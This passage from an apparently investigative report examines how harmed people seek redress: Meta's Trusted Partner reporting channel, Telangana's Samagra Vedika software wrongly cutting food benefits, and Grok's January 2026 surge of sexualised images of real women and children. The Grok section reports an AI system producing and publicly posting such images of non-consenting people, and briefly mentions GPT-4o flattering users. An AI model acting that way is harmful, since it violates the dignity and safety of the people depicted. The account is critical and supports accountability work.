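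3. An escalations team, on duty around the clock, decides how urgent the report is. Anything that might lead to imminent harm goes to the top of the queue. The team also considers whether the country is in crisis or close to an election.
4. The team consults a native speaker if the post is not in English, and a specialist if it may be harmful misinformation.
5. If it is unclear whether the post breaks a rule, the team may ask the Content Policy team, which writes the rules.
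6. Meta acts on the post or leaves it up, and tells the partner.

Meta says it uses no automation to assess these reports. More than 50 people worked on the programme in early 2023, but Meta would not say how many did so full time.

Partners matter most for rules that Meta applies only after an escalation. One of these covers false claims that could contribute to imminent violence, and Meta relies on partners to judge whether a claim is false and how dangerous it is. A partner can therefore get Meta to remove a post that an ordinary reviewer would have to leave up. But Meta still makes the decision. Internews complained that four years after the consultation on this rule, partners did not know how much proof they needed or who decided.

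One partner reported posts that falsely called a man a member of Islamic State, including one with a doctored photograph. Meta replied that the posts broke no rules, and removed them only after the man was murdered and the partner sent it a news report of the killing. Another partner tried to explain to Meta that "go kiss him" meant "go kill him" in the place where the partner worked, but said Meta was not interested. These reports failed at scope, one of the six filters.

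### What partners told Internews

In 2021, Internews proposed reviewing the programme jointly with Meta. Meta agreed, but withdrew in 2022 and declined to tell its partners about the review, so Internews could approach only organisations it already knew were partners. Twenty-four partners contributed, just over 5% of the total, and Internews also drew on its own experience of the programme.

Almost all those interviewed had waited more than a month for at least one answer, and more than a third had waited several months. Almost all had also sent reports that got only an automatic acknowledgement. Internews waited 232 days to hear that posts it had reported for inciting violence against LGBT people broke no rules. Every partner that had used the channel had reported something it thought would cause imminent harm, and two had stopped using it because of the delays.

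Meta answered partners in Ukraine unusually quickly. After Russia's invasion in 2022, they usually got an answer within 24 hours when they wanted a post removed, and within 48 to 72 hours in harder cases, such as official pages that occupying forces had taken over. Partners in Ethiopia sent similar reports through the same channel and regularly waited weeks or months. Internews concludes that Meta could respond as quickly anywhere as it did in Ukraine if it paid for enough staff. That seems right, although staff who read Tigrinya may be harder to find than staff who read Ukrainian.

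Outside Ukraine, the partners who got the best service often went around the official channel by using WhatsApp or Signal to message Meta employees they knew, or copied those employees into formal reports. One partner's results improved dramatically when Meta appointed a new contact for its country, who understood the issues and answered late at night. Another partner read about layoffs at Meta and thought of writing to Mark Zuckerberg to ask him not to fire its contact.

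Activists in Myanmar had relied on the same kind of contacts before 2018. Such contacts work well for people who have them, but the help can end when one employee leaves. It is also unclear whether Meta records messages sent to these contacts as reports. If it does not, its statistics miss some of the most urgent cases.

Meta objected that the sample was too small to give an accurate picture of the programme. The criticism is fair, since Internews approached organisations it knew, and unhappy ones may have been keener to take part. But even a biased sample can establish that some urgent reports waited for months. Only Meta could say how common such delays were, and it declined to give Internews its response times.

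### How a one-day median can hide waits of months

Meta later published some of the missing figures in *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025). A case can contain several items, such as posts, accounts or groups. The last row of the table shows the share of all reported items that were sent to the policy team.

| | Second quarter of 2022 | Second quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
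| Items reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Items sent to the policy team | over 40 | over 600 |
| Share of items sent to the policy team | 0.3% | 1.2% |

These figures are much better than the partners' accounts suggest, but both can be accurate. The median is the time taken by the middle case when cases are ranked by response time, so it does not depend on how slow the slowest cases are. If Meta received 1,000 cases and answered 810 within five days, more than 500 of them within a day, the median would be under a day even if the other 190 took three months each. The average would be more than 17 days, and all 190 slow cases could come from the same country.

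One partner told Internews that Meta now answered most of its reports within five days, but that about a fifth took weeks or got no answer.

The number of slow answers probably rose even though their share fell. If slow cases contained as many items on average as quick ones, the number of items that waited more than five days rose from about 3,700 in the second quarter of 2022 (31% of 11,800) to about 9,300 in the second quarter of 2024 (19% of 49,200).

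Meta told Internews that some answers take longer because partners often send borderline cases, which need complex investigations. Judging by Meta's own figures, this probably explains few of the delays. At the rate of 1,000 cases a month that Meta gave Internews, roughly 900 cases would have taken more than five days in the second quarter of 2022. The policy team received only about 40 items that quarter, so it could have delayed only a small fraction of those 900. Other specialists may have delayed some, but a staff shortage seems a more likely cause. Meta acknowledges in *Haitian Police Station Video* (2023, updated 2024) that its speed varies by region and type of abuse, depending on staffing and resources.

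Meta's median response time covers the period from receiving a case to sending a final response. Cases that never get a final response have no response time, so the median may exclude the worst failures. It certainly excludes emails that Meta discarded because they came from an unapproved address.

Meta also broke the figures down by region (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) and reported regional improvements in the share of cases resolved within five days. But these regions are too large for the figures to test what the partners told Internews. Europe combines Ukraine with France and Germany, and Africa combines Ethiopia with Egypt and Nigeria. Very slow answers in Ethiopia would hardly affect the African figure if most African reports came from elsewhere.

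### The Haitian police station video

Meta published these figures because of a case from Haiti. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of people trying to break into a police cell that held a suspected gang member. One person shouted that they were going to break the lock, and another yelled "they're already dead". Someone also used a phrase associated with Bwa Kale, a vigilante movement suspected of killings outside the law.

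A Trusted Partner reported the video 11 days after it appeared. Meta assessed whether it could lead to real-world harm and removed it eight days after the report. The video had been online for 19 days, but Meta's response-time figures would count such a case as eight days because Meta measures from when it receives a report.

Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board because it found the choice between safety and free expression difficult. The Board agreed that the video broke the rule against inciting violence, but overturned the removal. Meta can leave up posts that break its rules if they are newsworthy enough, and the Board concluded that Meta should have done so here because of the long delay. Removing the video after 19 days could do little to prevent an attack on the prisoner, while the footage still informed people about vigilante violence in Haiti.

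This reasoning holds only if the danger fades with time. A call to attack a man in a cell is much less dangerous once the attack has succeeded or failed. But a post that gives the name and neighbourhood of someone like Abrham's father can remain dangerous for as long as he lives there, so Meta should still remove it even after a long delay.

The Board also recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it answers partners, especially where it has little or no automated detection. The Board would consider the recommendation implemented once Meta had given it response times by country, internal targets and plans for correcting missed targets, and had published a summary. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta declared the work complete and cited the worldwide figures. Its update did not mention figures by country or targets.

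### Unpaid work and the risk of reprisals

Meta does not pay partners for their reports. The partners' staff read threats and descriptions of sexual violence, often aimed at their own communities, and then spend more time asking Meta for answers. The most active partners often do this work as part of projects funded by the US government, the European Commission or other public bodies. Internews therefore argues that taxpayers are paying part of the cost of keeping Meta's platforms safe.

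Meta replied that since 2021 it had given grants to roughly half its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. It describes the grants as general support for civil society rather than payment for a service. None of the partners interviewed had received one.

Some partners wanted payment, while others feared that taking Meta's money would make it harder to criticise the company. Most were willing to work unpaid if Meta put enough staff on the programme and responded to them. One partner said a Meta employee had told them not to expect too much because the programme makes no money. The partner compared the programme to a fire escape, which buildings must have even though it makes no money.

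Reporting can also put partners in danger, because some report posts by armed groups or by their own governments. After Venezuela's election in July 2024, for example, partners reported posts that exposed protesters and opposition supporters to arrest, according to Meta's human rights report for 2024 (Meta, 2025). Some partners worry that Meta's public policy staff, who often deal with governments, can see who has reported what.

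Meta built the reporting tool in the app after partners said that email was unsafe. One of the organisations that had asked for an alternative told Internews that it barely used the tool, and that Meta had consulted it only after building a prototype. Partners also disliked having to report from their personal accounts.

Meta does not publish a list of its partners, although its *Bringing local context to our global standards* (2023) names a few, including Tech4Peace in Iraq and Defy Hate Now in South Sudan. Secrecy protects the others, but people who need help may not know whom to ask. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a complaints procedure should be known to the people it is for. A public helpline could pass requests to partners without revealing who they are, but it would need staff.

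### People whom no partner knows

Internews counted 73 countries with no partner of their own and found that most of the others had only one or two. Many of the 465 partners were also inactive. In early 2024, Meta wrote that just over 250, in more than 90 countries, were reporting at any given time.

A good partner can help many people who could not reach Meta themselves. It knows the rules, keeps evidence and knows where to send a report, so a case is more likely to pass several of the six filters. But the partner must first learn of the threat. If partners hear about only one in 20 threatened people, the reporting rate through this channel cannot exceed 5%, however well Meta handles the reports.

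Meta says the programme was never meant to be its only emergency route. It also has automated detection, ordinary user reports and a channel for human rights defenders, and it works with a digital security helpline run by the campaign group Access Now. The channel and the helpline are mainly for activists and others who defend human rights. A chemistry professor whose neighbours have started calling him a traitor might not think of himself as a human rights defender, and his son might not either.

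### Governments have their own routes

Governments can also ask Meta to remove posts, and some want to silence critics. Internews notes that officials and police may be able to escalate cases directly to Meta's staff. In April 2025 the news outlet Drop Site News alleged that Meta had complied with 94% of Israel's takedown requests and was helping a campaign against pro-Palestinian posts, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report alleges Meta facilitated Israeli-led crackdown on pro-Palestinian content*.

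Meta (2025) rejected the allegations on 2 June, writing that it does not remove content "simply because someone tells us to". Meta first checks whether a post breaks Meta's own rules. If it does not, Meta carries out a legal review and then considers the effect on human rights.

Israel's 94% success rate may reflect mostly real violations, or reviewers may have deferred to it. Outsiders would need to see the posts to judge whether Meta was too compliant. Comparing Israel's rate with that of Trusted Partners would also help, but Meta did not provide a figure when Internews asked what share of partners' reports led to action.

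SMEX, a digital rights group, says that in 2024 Meta removed too many Palestinian posts and too little incitement in Hebrew. Deference to Israel could explain that pattern, but so could weak moderation in Hebrew. Meta says it has put more resources into Hebrew moderation.

Meta's procedure also makes government influence hard to measure. If an official reports a post that breaks Meta's rules, Meta can remove it under those rules, and it then counts the removal with millions of others in its general enforcement figures. Meta publishes separate figures for posts it restricts because of local law. By early 2025 it was notifying nearly all users whose posts it had restricted for that reason.

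Meta does sometimes refuse government requests to take down content. In 2024 it rejected requests from the Georgian government to remove content about protests where it judged that the requests conflicted with international human rights standards. However, Meta (2026) writes in its human rights report for 2025 that government requests to restrict content have been increasing.

Partners must be independent of governments, which gives the Trusted Partner channel some protection against this kind of misuse. European Union law gives approved "trusted flaggers" a similar role but does not exclude public bodies. Even an independent partner can be biased or mistaken, so Meta still has to check its reports. If Meta speeds up the channel without adding reviewers who know the country, it will also remove legitimate posts faster.

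### The programme since 2025

Meta says in its *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025) that it overhauled the partners' reporting channel between June 2024 and June 2025 and now responds to urgent reports faster, but it does not say how much faster. Its human rights report for 2025 gives no response times for partners either.

The number of items Meta removed as a result of the programme fell from more than 100,000 in 2024 to a little over 60,000 in 2025. Meta's looser rules on hateful conduct, which took effect in January 2025, may explain part of the fall, because some posts that partners could once have reported successfully no longer break the rules. Partners may also have sent fewer reports because USAID, which had funded some of their monitoring, closed in 2025. Meta did not publish the number of items reported that year, so it is impossible to tell whether partners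 reported less or Meta rejected more.

Meta names 20 countries and territories, including Sudan, Somalia and Ukraine, where partners provided information or identified harmful content in 2025. The list does not include Ethiopia or Myanmar, but it is not complete.

Partners' warnings can lead Meta to change how it moderates content during a crisis, as well as to remove individual posts. In 2025, as the M23 armed group seized territory in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, partners told Meta that violence between communities was becoming more likely. Meta then declared a crisis under its internal protocol, reviewed the keywords it used to find harmful posts, and asked partners which false rumours might lead to violence. Once Meta adds a rumour to its list of harmful claims, it can remove later posts that repeat it without investigating each one from the beginning.

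A crisis declaration matters more now that Meta waits for user reports before acting on many less severe violations. In countries in conflict or crisis, Meta may turn proactive detection back on for some rules, including those on hateful conduct, as it did in Libya. A partner that persuades Meta to do this can protect people it does not know about, including people who could not have reported harmful posts.

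## Telangana: benefits refused by software the claimants never saw

In 2021, officials in the Indian city of Hyderabad refused Bismillah Bee a card for subsidised food because a program had linked her husband, a rickshaw puller, to somebody else's car. The state of Telangana had bought the program, Samagra Vedika, from Posidex Technologies, so Posidex was the developer and the state was the deployer. Bismillah Bee dealt only with the state, unlike Abrham Meareg, who knew which company he had to reach.

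Her case comes from *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana*, an investigation Al Jazeera published in January 2024 (Pulitzer Center, 2024). Amnesty International (2024) later published a technical analysis of the software.

India promises subsidised grain to about two thirds of its 1.4 billion people. To get it in Telangana, a family needs a food security card, usually called a ration card. The family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year (about $1,800) in the countryside or 200,000 in a city, and must not own a four-wheeled vehicle. Nobody in it may have a regular job or own a business such as a shop. Officials used to check this by visiting homes and reading documents. In 2016 the state began requiring them to consult Samagra Vedika first. Posidex had built the system for Hyderabad's police, to profile people of interest. By 2018 the state was using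 it for most of its welfare schemes.

### How a rickshaw puller acquired a car

The state keeps separate databases of ration cards, vehicles, houses, pensions, electricity connections and much else. Samagra Vedika searches as many as 30 of them, and the state had more than 380 million records with which to develop it. The databases have no common identification number that would connect them all, and different offices may spell the same person's name in different ways. A program that looked for exact matches would therefore miss many real ones. Samagra Vedika uses entity resolution, a technique for estimating whether two records that differ slightly describe the same person. As Amnesty International explains, it generally works like this:

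1. The software cleans the data and sorts the records into groups that might contain matches. Comparing every record with every other would mean about 72 quadrillion comparisons.
2. Within each group, it compares records in pairs and gives each pair a score for similarity. Telangana's presentation to the World Bank suggests that it compares names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names.
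3. It treats pairs that score above a chosen threshold as the same person, and combines their records into one profile.

Samagra Vedika then checks the profile against the rules for the benefit. If the profile includes a car, the system marks the family as ineligible.

The scoring method is secret, but an invented one shows how the error could happen. Suppose the software gives up to 50 points for similar names, 30 for similar addresses and 20 for the same father's name, and links any records that score at least 70. Bismillah Bee's husband was called Syed Ali, and the car belonged to a Syed Hyder Ali. Their names might score 42 points and two addresses in the same street another 30, so the software would link them at 72. A threshold of 80 would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have missed a real car owner who scored 72 because one office had left out his middle name and his father's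 name.

Large families run a greater risk, because one member's false match can disqualify the whole family. If each person has a 0.5% chance of being falsely linked to a car, the risk for the 13 people living in Bismillah Bee's three-room house is about 6%, assuming they all count as one family.

Someone has to choose the threshold, and Amnesty International says a common method is to assign a financial cost to each kind of error and pick the threshold with the lowest total. The result depends on whose costs are counted. The state pays for food it did not owe when the software misses a car owner, but it saves money when the software wrongly excludes a poor family, and the family bears the cost. Nobody outside Posidex and the state knows whether either of them used this method, or which of them set the threshold.

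### From the cancelled card to the Supreme Court

The state cancelled Bismillah Bee's card in 2016. Until then, she and her husband could buy up to 12 kilograms of rice a month at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40. She applied to local officials for a new card and waited more than four years. It is unclear whether Samagra Vedika caused the cancellation, and nobody had yet identified an error that Posidex could have learned about.

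The refusal came in 2021, while Bismillah Bee's husband was dying of cancer. The officials she could ask saw the system's conclusion that the family had a four-wheeler, but apparently could not see how the system had reached it. S.Q. Masood, an activist with the Hyderabad non-profit ASEEM, told the Pulitzer Center investigation that local officials used to be able to explain such decisions, but "now the officials just don't know". Bismillah Bee said nobody came to her house to check. If Posidex received any data about her case, she would have appeared in it as another ineligible claimant the system had found.

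With ASEEM's help, she obtained the car's registration number and traced its real owner. The officials then agreed that the algorithm had made an error, but refused her again, this time saying the family's income was too high, which the investigation found was false. The officials now knew about a specific false match and could have told Posidex, but no published account describes a procedure for doing so. The new reason also made a correction less likely, because a refusal based on income does not look like a matching error in the records.

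Masood had meanwhile gone to court on behalf of excluded families. Telangana's High Court dismissed his case in March 2021 because the government had lifted the pandemic lockdown. He appealed, and in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (Supreme Court of India, 2022) the judges ordered the state to carry out field checks on all the cancelled cards. They also told the Chief Secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, to explain what checks had preceded the cancellations. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that the court told the state's lawyers, "It is not a luxury litigation." The order applied only to the state, so Posidex would learn of any errors only if the state passed them on.

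Bismillah Bee was still waiting for a card in January 2024. Officials had also refused Maher Bee, another Hyderabad woman, because of a car, although her family had none and polio had left her husband unable to drive. In November 2023 the High Court found her eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued new ones. According to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, at least five women had gone to the High Court, which found two of them eligible.

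### What the rechecks found

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and refused 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of these decisions, because the state did not use it for food cards before 2016. At the Supreme Court hearing, the judges noted that the state had considered 17 parameters before cancelling cards, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious*. The government at first said that everyone it had removed was a fraudulent claimant.

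The court-ordered checks disproved that within three months. The table gives the latest published figures, from July 2022. The last two rows are subtractions.

| Group | Cards | Approved after a recheck |
|---|---|---|
| All cancelled cards covered by the order | about 1,900,000 | – |
| Families who applied for a recheck | 491,899 | – |
| Applications the state had processed | 205,734 | 15,471 (7.5%) |
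| Applications still waiting | 286,165 | unknown |
| Cards for which nobody had applied | about 1,400,000 | unknown |

If the same share of the waiting applications were valid, about another 21,500 families were going without food the state owed them.

The 7.5% is a much weaker guide to the 1.4 million cards for which nobody applied. Even if every recheck was correct, the share of wrongful cancellations among all 1.9 million could be as low as 0.8%, if the state was right about everyone it had not rechecked, or as high as 90%, if it was wrong about all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but it is hard to say whether the true figure is above or below 7.5%. Families who owned cars had little reason to apply, which would make errors rarer among those who did not apply. But some eligible families probably never heard about the rechecks, or had given up after years of refusals.

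The rechecks could also be wrong. An official who accepted that a family had no car could still wrongly refuse the family for another reason, as happened to Bismillah Bee. On the other hand, some of the families approved in 2022 may have been ineligible when they lost their cards and become poorer since. The 7.5% covers wrongful cancellations of every kind, so it does not measure how often the software makes false matches.

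The government had said that the system linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of all cases, and that it had corrected most of these errors. The Pulitzer Center investigation treats the rechecks as proof that the true rate is much higher, but they don't quite prove this because the two figures measure different things. The bigger problem with the government's figure is that a low error rate across all families can hide a high one among the families who lose their food benefits. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 families, 50 own a car. The software finds 48 of the 50, and wrongly links 2% of the other 950, or 19 families, to a stranger's car. It is wrong about only 21 of the 1,000 families, but 19 of the 67 it flags, or 28%, have no car.

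Rechecks elsewhere in India found far more errors. The northern state of Haryana stopped thousands of old-age pensions using a different system, Family ID, which listed many living people as dead. One of them, a 102-year-old man, held a mock wedding procession in 2022 to prove that he was alive. The Reporters' Collective reports that Haryana's chief minister admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners removed through Family ID (70%) were eligible. That figure cannot be applied to Telangana, but it is a good reason not to assume that errors are rare among people whose cases were not rechecked.

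With far less work, Telangana could have estimated the share of wrongful cancellations to within about two percentage points by visiting 1,000 families chosen at random from all those who had lost their cards. A sample would not have restored cards to families outside it, so the court was right to order checks for everyone. But the sample would have included people who never complained, and the state could have done it in 2016, before cancelling so many cards.

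### The case for the software

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's information technology department, told the investigation that the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion, which led to corruption. He said that Samagra Vedika was transparent and accountable, and that departments had tested it on samples in various places and found "very high levels of accuracy". Posidex says on its website that it can save a state "a few hundred crores every year" (several billion rupees). Neither the state nor the company has published data that would let anyone check these claims.

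There is better evidence that the old methods were bad. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined a Telangana pension scheme for 2018 to 2021. The CAG's *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* found that officials had approved 312 of 960 sampled pensions without a verification report. In 38 cases, local officials had used their own fingerprints or other biometrics to draw the pensions of people who had died. The auditor also compared the pension list with vehicle records and found more than 10,000 recipients whose households had a car or heavy vehicle. Some of these may be false matches too, but 32 of the 480 recipients the auditor surveyed in person were ineligible by their own account.

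The auditor blamed part of this on the lack of a link between the pension system and other databases, and the government promised to create one. This is a reasonable use of record matching, because officials can use the matches to choose which families to visit and then check in person whether they have a car.

Telangana's rules left the decision to officials, who could accept the system's result or overrule it by giving reasons and evidence. But this safeguard works only if officials look at the evidence before refusing someone. *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part II)* (Tapasya, 2024) reports interviews with officials in three states, including Telangana. These officials disqualified people based on the result on their screens, without cross-checking it, and looked at a case only after someone complained. Some said they trusted the algorithm because people lie about their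 wealth. An official who believes this is likely to treat a poor woman's denial that she owns a car as further evidence of fraud.

### Why complaints stopped at the state

A correction would have had to pass from the claimant to a local official, then to the department that ran the system, and finally to Posidex. At each stage, someone had reasons not to pass it on. Local officials had to justify overruling the software but not accepting its result. If an official approved a family that did own a car, an auditor might find the payment later, but a wrongful refusal would be discovered only if the family complained.

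The state also promoted Samagra Vedika as a way to save money, and a simple total of subsidies saved counts food withheld from eligible families as a success. If 75 of every 1,000 cancellations are wrong, the total includes the food withheld from those 75 families. Subtracting these mistakes would have reduced the savings the state could report. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, told the Pulitzer Center investigation that governments have to find enough fraud to justify the cost of such systems, which encourages them to accept more false accusations. Nobody has shown that Telangana chose its threshold for that reason.

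Posidex may therefore have received misleading information about how well its product worked. Auditors who check the list of people receiving benefits can find a car owner whom the software missed, but not a family it wrongly excluded, because that family is no longer on the list. If the state reported only the missed car owners, and Posidex adjusted its software to catch more of them, the software would exclude even more eligible people.

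Closer ties between the company and the state might not have solved this. Posidex's managing director, G.T. Venkateshwar Rao, once worked for the Telangana government, according to his ADB conference biography, *Venkateshwar Rao*, so the company could presumably have asked the state how many of its matches were wrong. But it had a commercial reason not to ask, because it sells the system to other states on the promise of savings.

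Outsiders who tried to find the errors themselves got little help from the state or Posidex. The state refused to release the source code under India's Right to Information Act, saying that the company had "rights over" it. The law allows the release of trade secrets when the public interest is strong enough, but Amnesty International found that officials had not considered this. An official offered the journalists a demonstration of the system, but it was a fast slide show that they could not record. Posidex did not give the journalists an interview or answer Amnesty.

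Amnesty then planned to test EntityMatch, the general Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based, by submitting records of invented people and seeing which ones it matched. It gave up after a year of work, mainly because access cost too much. The test would have covered only the product, not Telangana's own settings or data.

Bismillah Bee needed only the car's registration number to expose her false match, and it took a non-profit's help to get it. The state could have sent that number to every family it accused of owning a car and given them a few weeks to object before it stopped their food. Such a notice would explain much less than the EU's AI Act requires for some decisions, but it would let people spot the most obvious mistakes. The state could also have required officials to record each successful objection as a false match and send it to Posidex, even when they then refused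 the family for another reason.

### New cards in 2025 and 2026

A new state government took office in December 2023 and invited applications for ration cards. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that it was using the same technology to process them. A year later the government put more emphasis on visits. The News Minute's *Telangana to issue new ration cards to eligible from Jan 26* describes field checks planned for January 2025, with the old eligibility rules still in force. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* reports that officials also visited homes to check later applications, looking at vehicles and electricity bills, among other things. Maher Bee had by then waited 14 months since the High Court found her eligible.

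The number of people with cards has since grown quickly. Between February and May 2025 the state added about 1.7 million names to existing cards, the first such additions in eight years (The Siasat Daily, *Telangana adds 17 lakh new names to ration cards after 8 years*). This did not help families who had no card. In July the state began handing out more than 560,000 new cards, which brought the total to 9.56 million households (South First, *No bribes, no brokers*, 2025). In August 2026 it launched cards with QR codes for 10.5 million families (Hindustan Times, *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families*, 2026).

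Some of the new cards probably went to families who should never have lost their old ones, but the totals do not separate these families from first-time applicants. It is unclear whether officials still consult Samagra Vedika before they visit. If they do, an official could now catch a false match like Bismillah Bee's during the visit, provided he trusts what he sees at the house over the system's output.

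## Grok in January 2026: sexualised images of people who were not users

Between late December 2025 and mid-January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which Grok's account posted publicly. Many of the people pictured had X accounts, but they had not asked Grok for anything. xAI both makes Grok and owns X, so they should have found it easier than Bismillah Bee did to reach the right company. But people who complained waited days, and one woman says some of the images of her were still online in March.

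### The surge and its scale

From December 2024, paying subscribers could tag Grok's account in a post on X and ask it to edit an image, and a year later X opened image generation to all users, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. When a user asked Grok to alter somebody's photograph, it posted the result as a public reply. Requests to undress people increased through December and soared on the 31st, after Elon Musk, xAI's founder, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* analysis, counted 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

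Several researchers estimated how many of the images were sexualised. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) made the first count for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gave a figure from deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. On 22 January, the *Times* published its own estimate and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.

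| Who counted | Period | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Images from Grok's account | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour |
| *New York Times* | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 of the 4.4 million images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
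| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | A random 20,000 of 4.6 million images | 65%, or 3.0 million, were sexualised, about 23,000 of them images of children |

AI models did most of the sorting. The *Times* total is lower partly because it covers only women and is deliberately cautious. The estimate for children is less certain than the others because it rests on 101 images in the sample. From sampling error alone, the true number could be about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000, but that number is the middle of the range.

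None of these counts measured consent. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total probably includes some pictures that people wanted of themselves. Even if half the pictures were wanted, the number left would be very large. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023.

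### Why satisfied users hid the harm

Grok usually produced the picture a user asked for, so a rating from that user would have counted as a success, as users' ratings did when GPT-4o flattered them. The traffic looked like a success too. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that four days of heavy use had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but did not mention the images.

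The people pictured barely appear in such data. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok came from someone other than the author of the original post. That figure includes ordinary questions as well as requests for images, so it does not prove that 97.5% of the people pictured were unwilling. The software recognised a public figure in only 6% of the images. Most of the other people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers, who could not count on a large audience or a lawyer.

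On X, the people depicted had a chance of finding the picture because it usually appeared under a post they had written, but Grok's own app and website produce images in private. One of four people bringing a proposed class action against xAI, called South Carolina Roe in court papers, alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her from photographs taken when she was a child. Nobody shared the images on X, and the lawsuit does not say that she uses X. She heard in February 2026 that her father had been arrested on charges related to child sexual abuse material, and without the arrest she might never have known there was anything to report.

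### What a pictured person could do

The obvious first step was to report the post. Most accounts of what happened next come from lawsuits against xAI, and no court has yet tested them.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, asked Grok to remove images of her and also reported them to X. According to the complaint quoted by The Independent, X emailed her that it had found no violation, and much of the material stayed public for more than seven days. She said X later promised not to allow such images, according to North State Journal's *Mother of Musk’s child sues AI company over sexual deepfake images* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that by her account the images continued after X restricted Grok, and that she lost her verified status and advertising revenue.

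The lead plaintiff in the class action posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and the next morning found an altered version showing her in a bikini. The altered image was visible for three days, and she missed work while trying to get it removed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl, says that on about 2 January she reported images altered to undress her and remove her hijab. Her complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), alleges that X hid the images from her but left them visible to everyone else. If so, a less persistent person would have assumed that the report had worked. She says that by 20 March X had concealed or removed more of the images, but some were still public.

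Better evidence comes from CCDH, which was not pursuing a claim of its own. On 15 January its researchers could still open 29% of the sexualised images of children in their sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts.

Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* explains that asking Grok to delete an image could make matters worse, because the person may be accepting terms of service that send any lawsuit to a court of xAI's choosing. Meta made a similar argument about Facebook's terms in Kenya. When the BBC asked xAI about a woman whose clothes Grok had digitally removed, it got an automatic reply reading "legacy media lies", as Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026) reports.

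Al-Khatahtbeh also went to the police, who advised her nine days later to make her X account private. That might have protected photographs she posted later, but it did nothing about the images already circulating. Priyanka Chaturvedi, an Indian member of parliament, got a much quicker response. She complained to India's technology ministry on 2 January, and within hours the ministry sent X a notice demanding an explanation, according to BOOM's *Put Her in a Bikini*.

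As a last resort, the people in the images could sue. To sue the person who requested an image, they had to find out who that was. Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* pointed this out in 2025, months before the surge, when a woman asked about her options. If they sued the company, it might be protected by Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Al-Khatahtbeh argues that no user posted these images, because Grok made them and Grok's account published them. This argument seems strong, since a request for a picture is different from the picture itself, but the court has not ruled on it.

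Such cases are slow, and the two sides in the class action were still arguing about where to hear it eight months after it began. xAI argued that the three plaintiffs who use X had agreed to sue only in northern Texas, because they had clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms and kept using their accounts. In late September 2026, a California judge refused to pause or move the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In Britain, the MP Jess Asato filed a claim in June under data protection and privacy law, and in July she sought an order to stop Grok producing sexualised images of her (JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026)).

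In March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court threatened xAI with a penalty of €100,000 a day if it went on generating and distributing non-consensual nude images, according to King Law (2026), an American law firm that recruits claimants against the company. Such an order also protects people who have not sued and may not know that images of them exist.

### What made X change

X restricted Grok twice in January. The dates below come mostly from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

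| Date | Pressure on X | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation, and India demands a report within 72 hours | – |
| 3 January | – | Musk warns that people who use Grok to make illegal content will be treated as if they had uploaded it |
| 5–7 January | Bouchaud and Oh's counts appear | – |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | X limits image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers |
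| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | – |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X says it will stop Grok's account altering pictures to show real people in revealing clothing |

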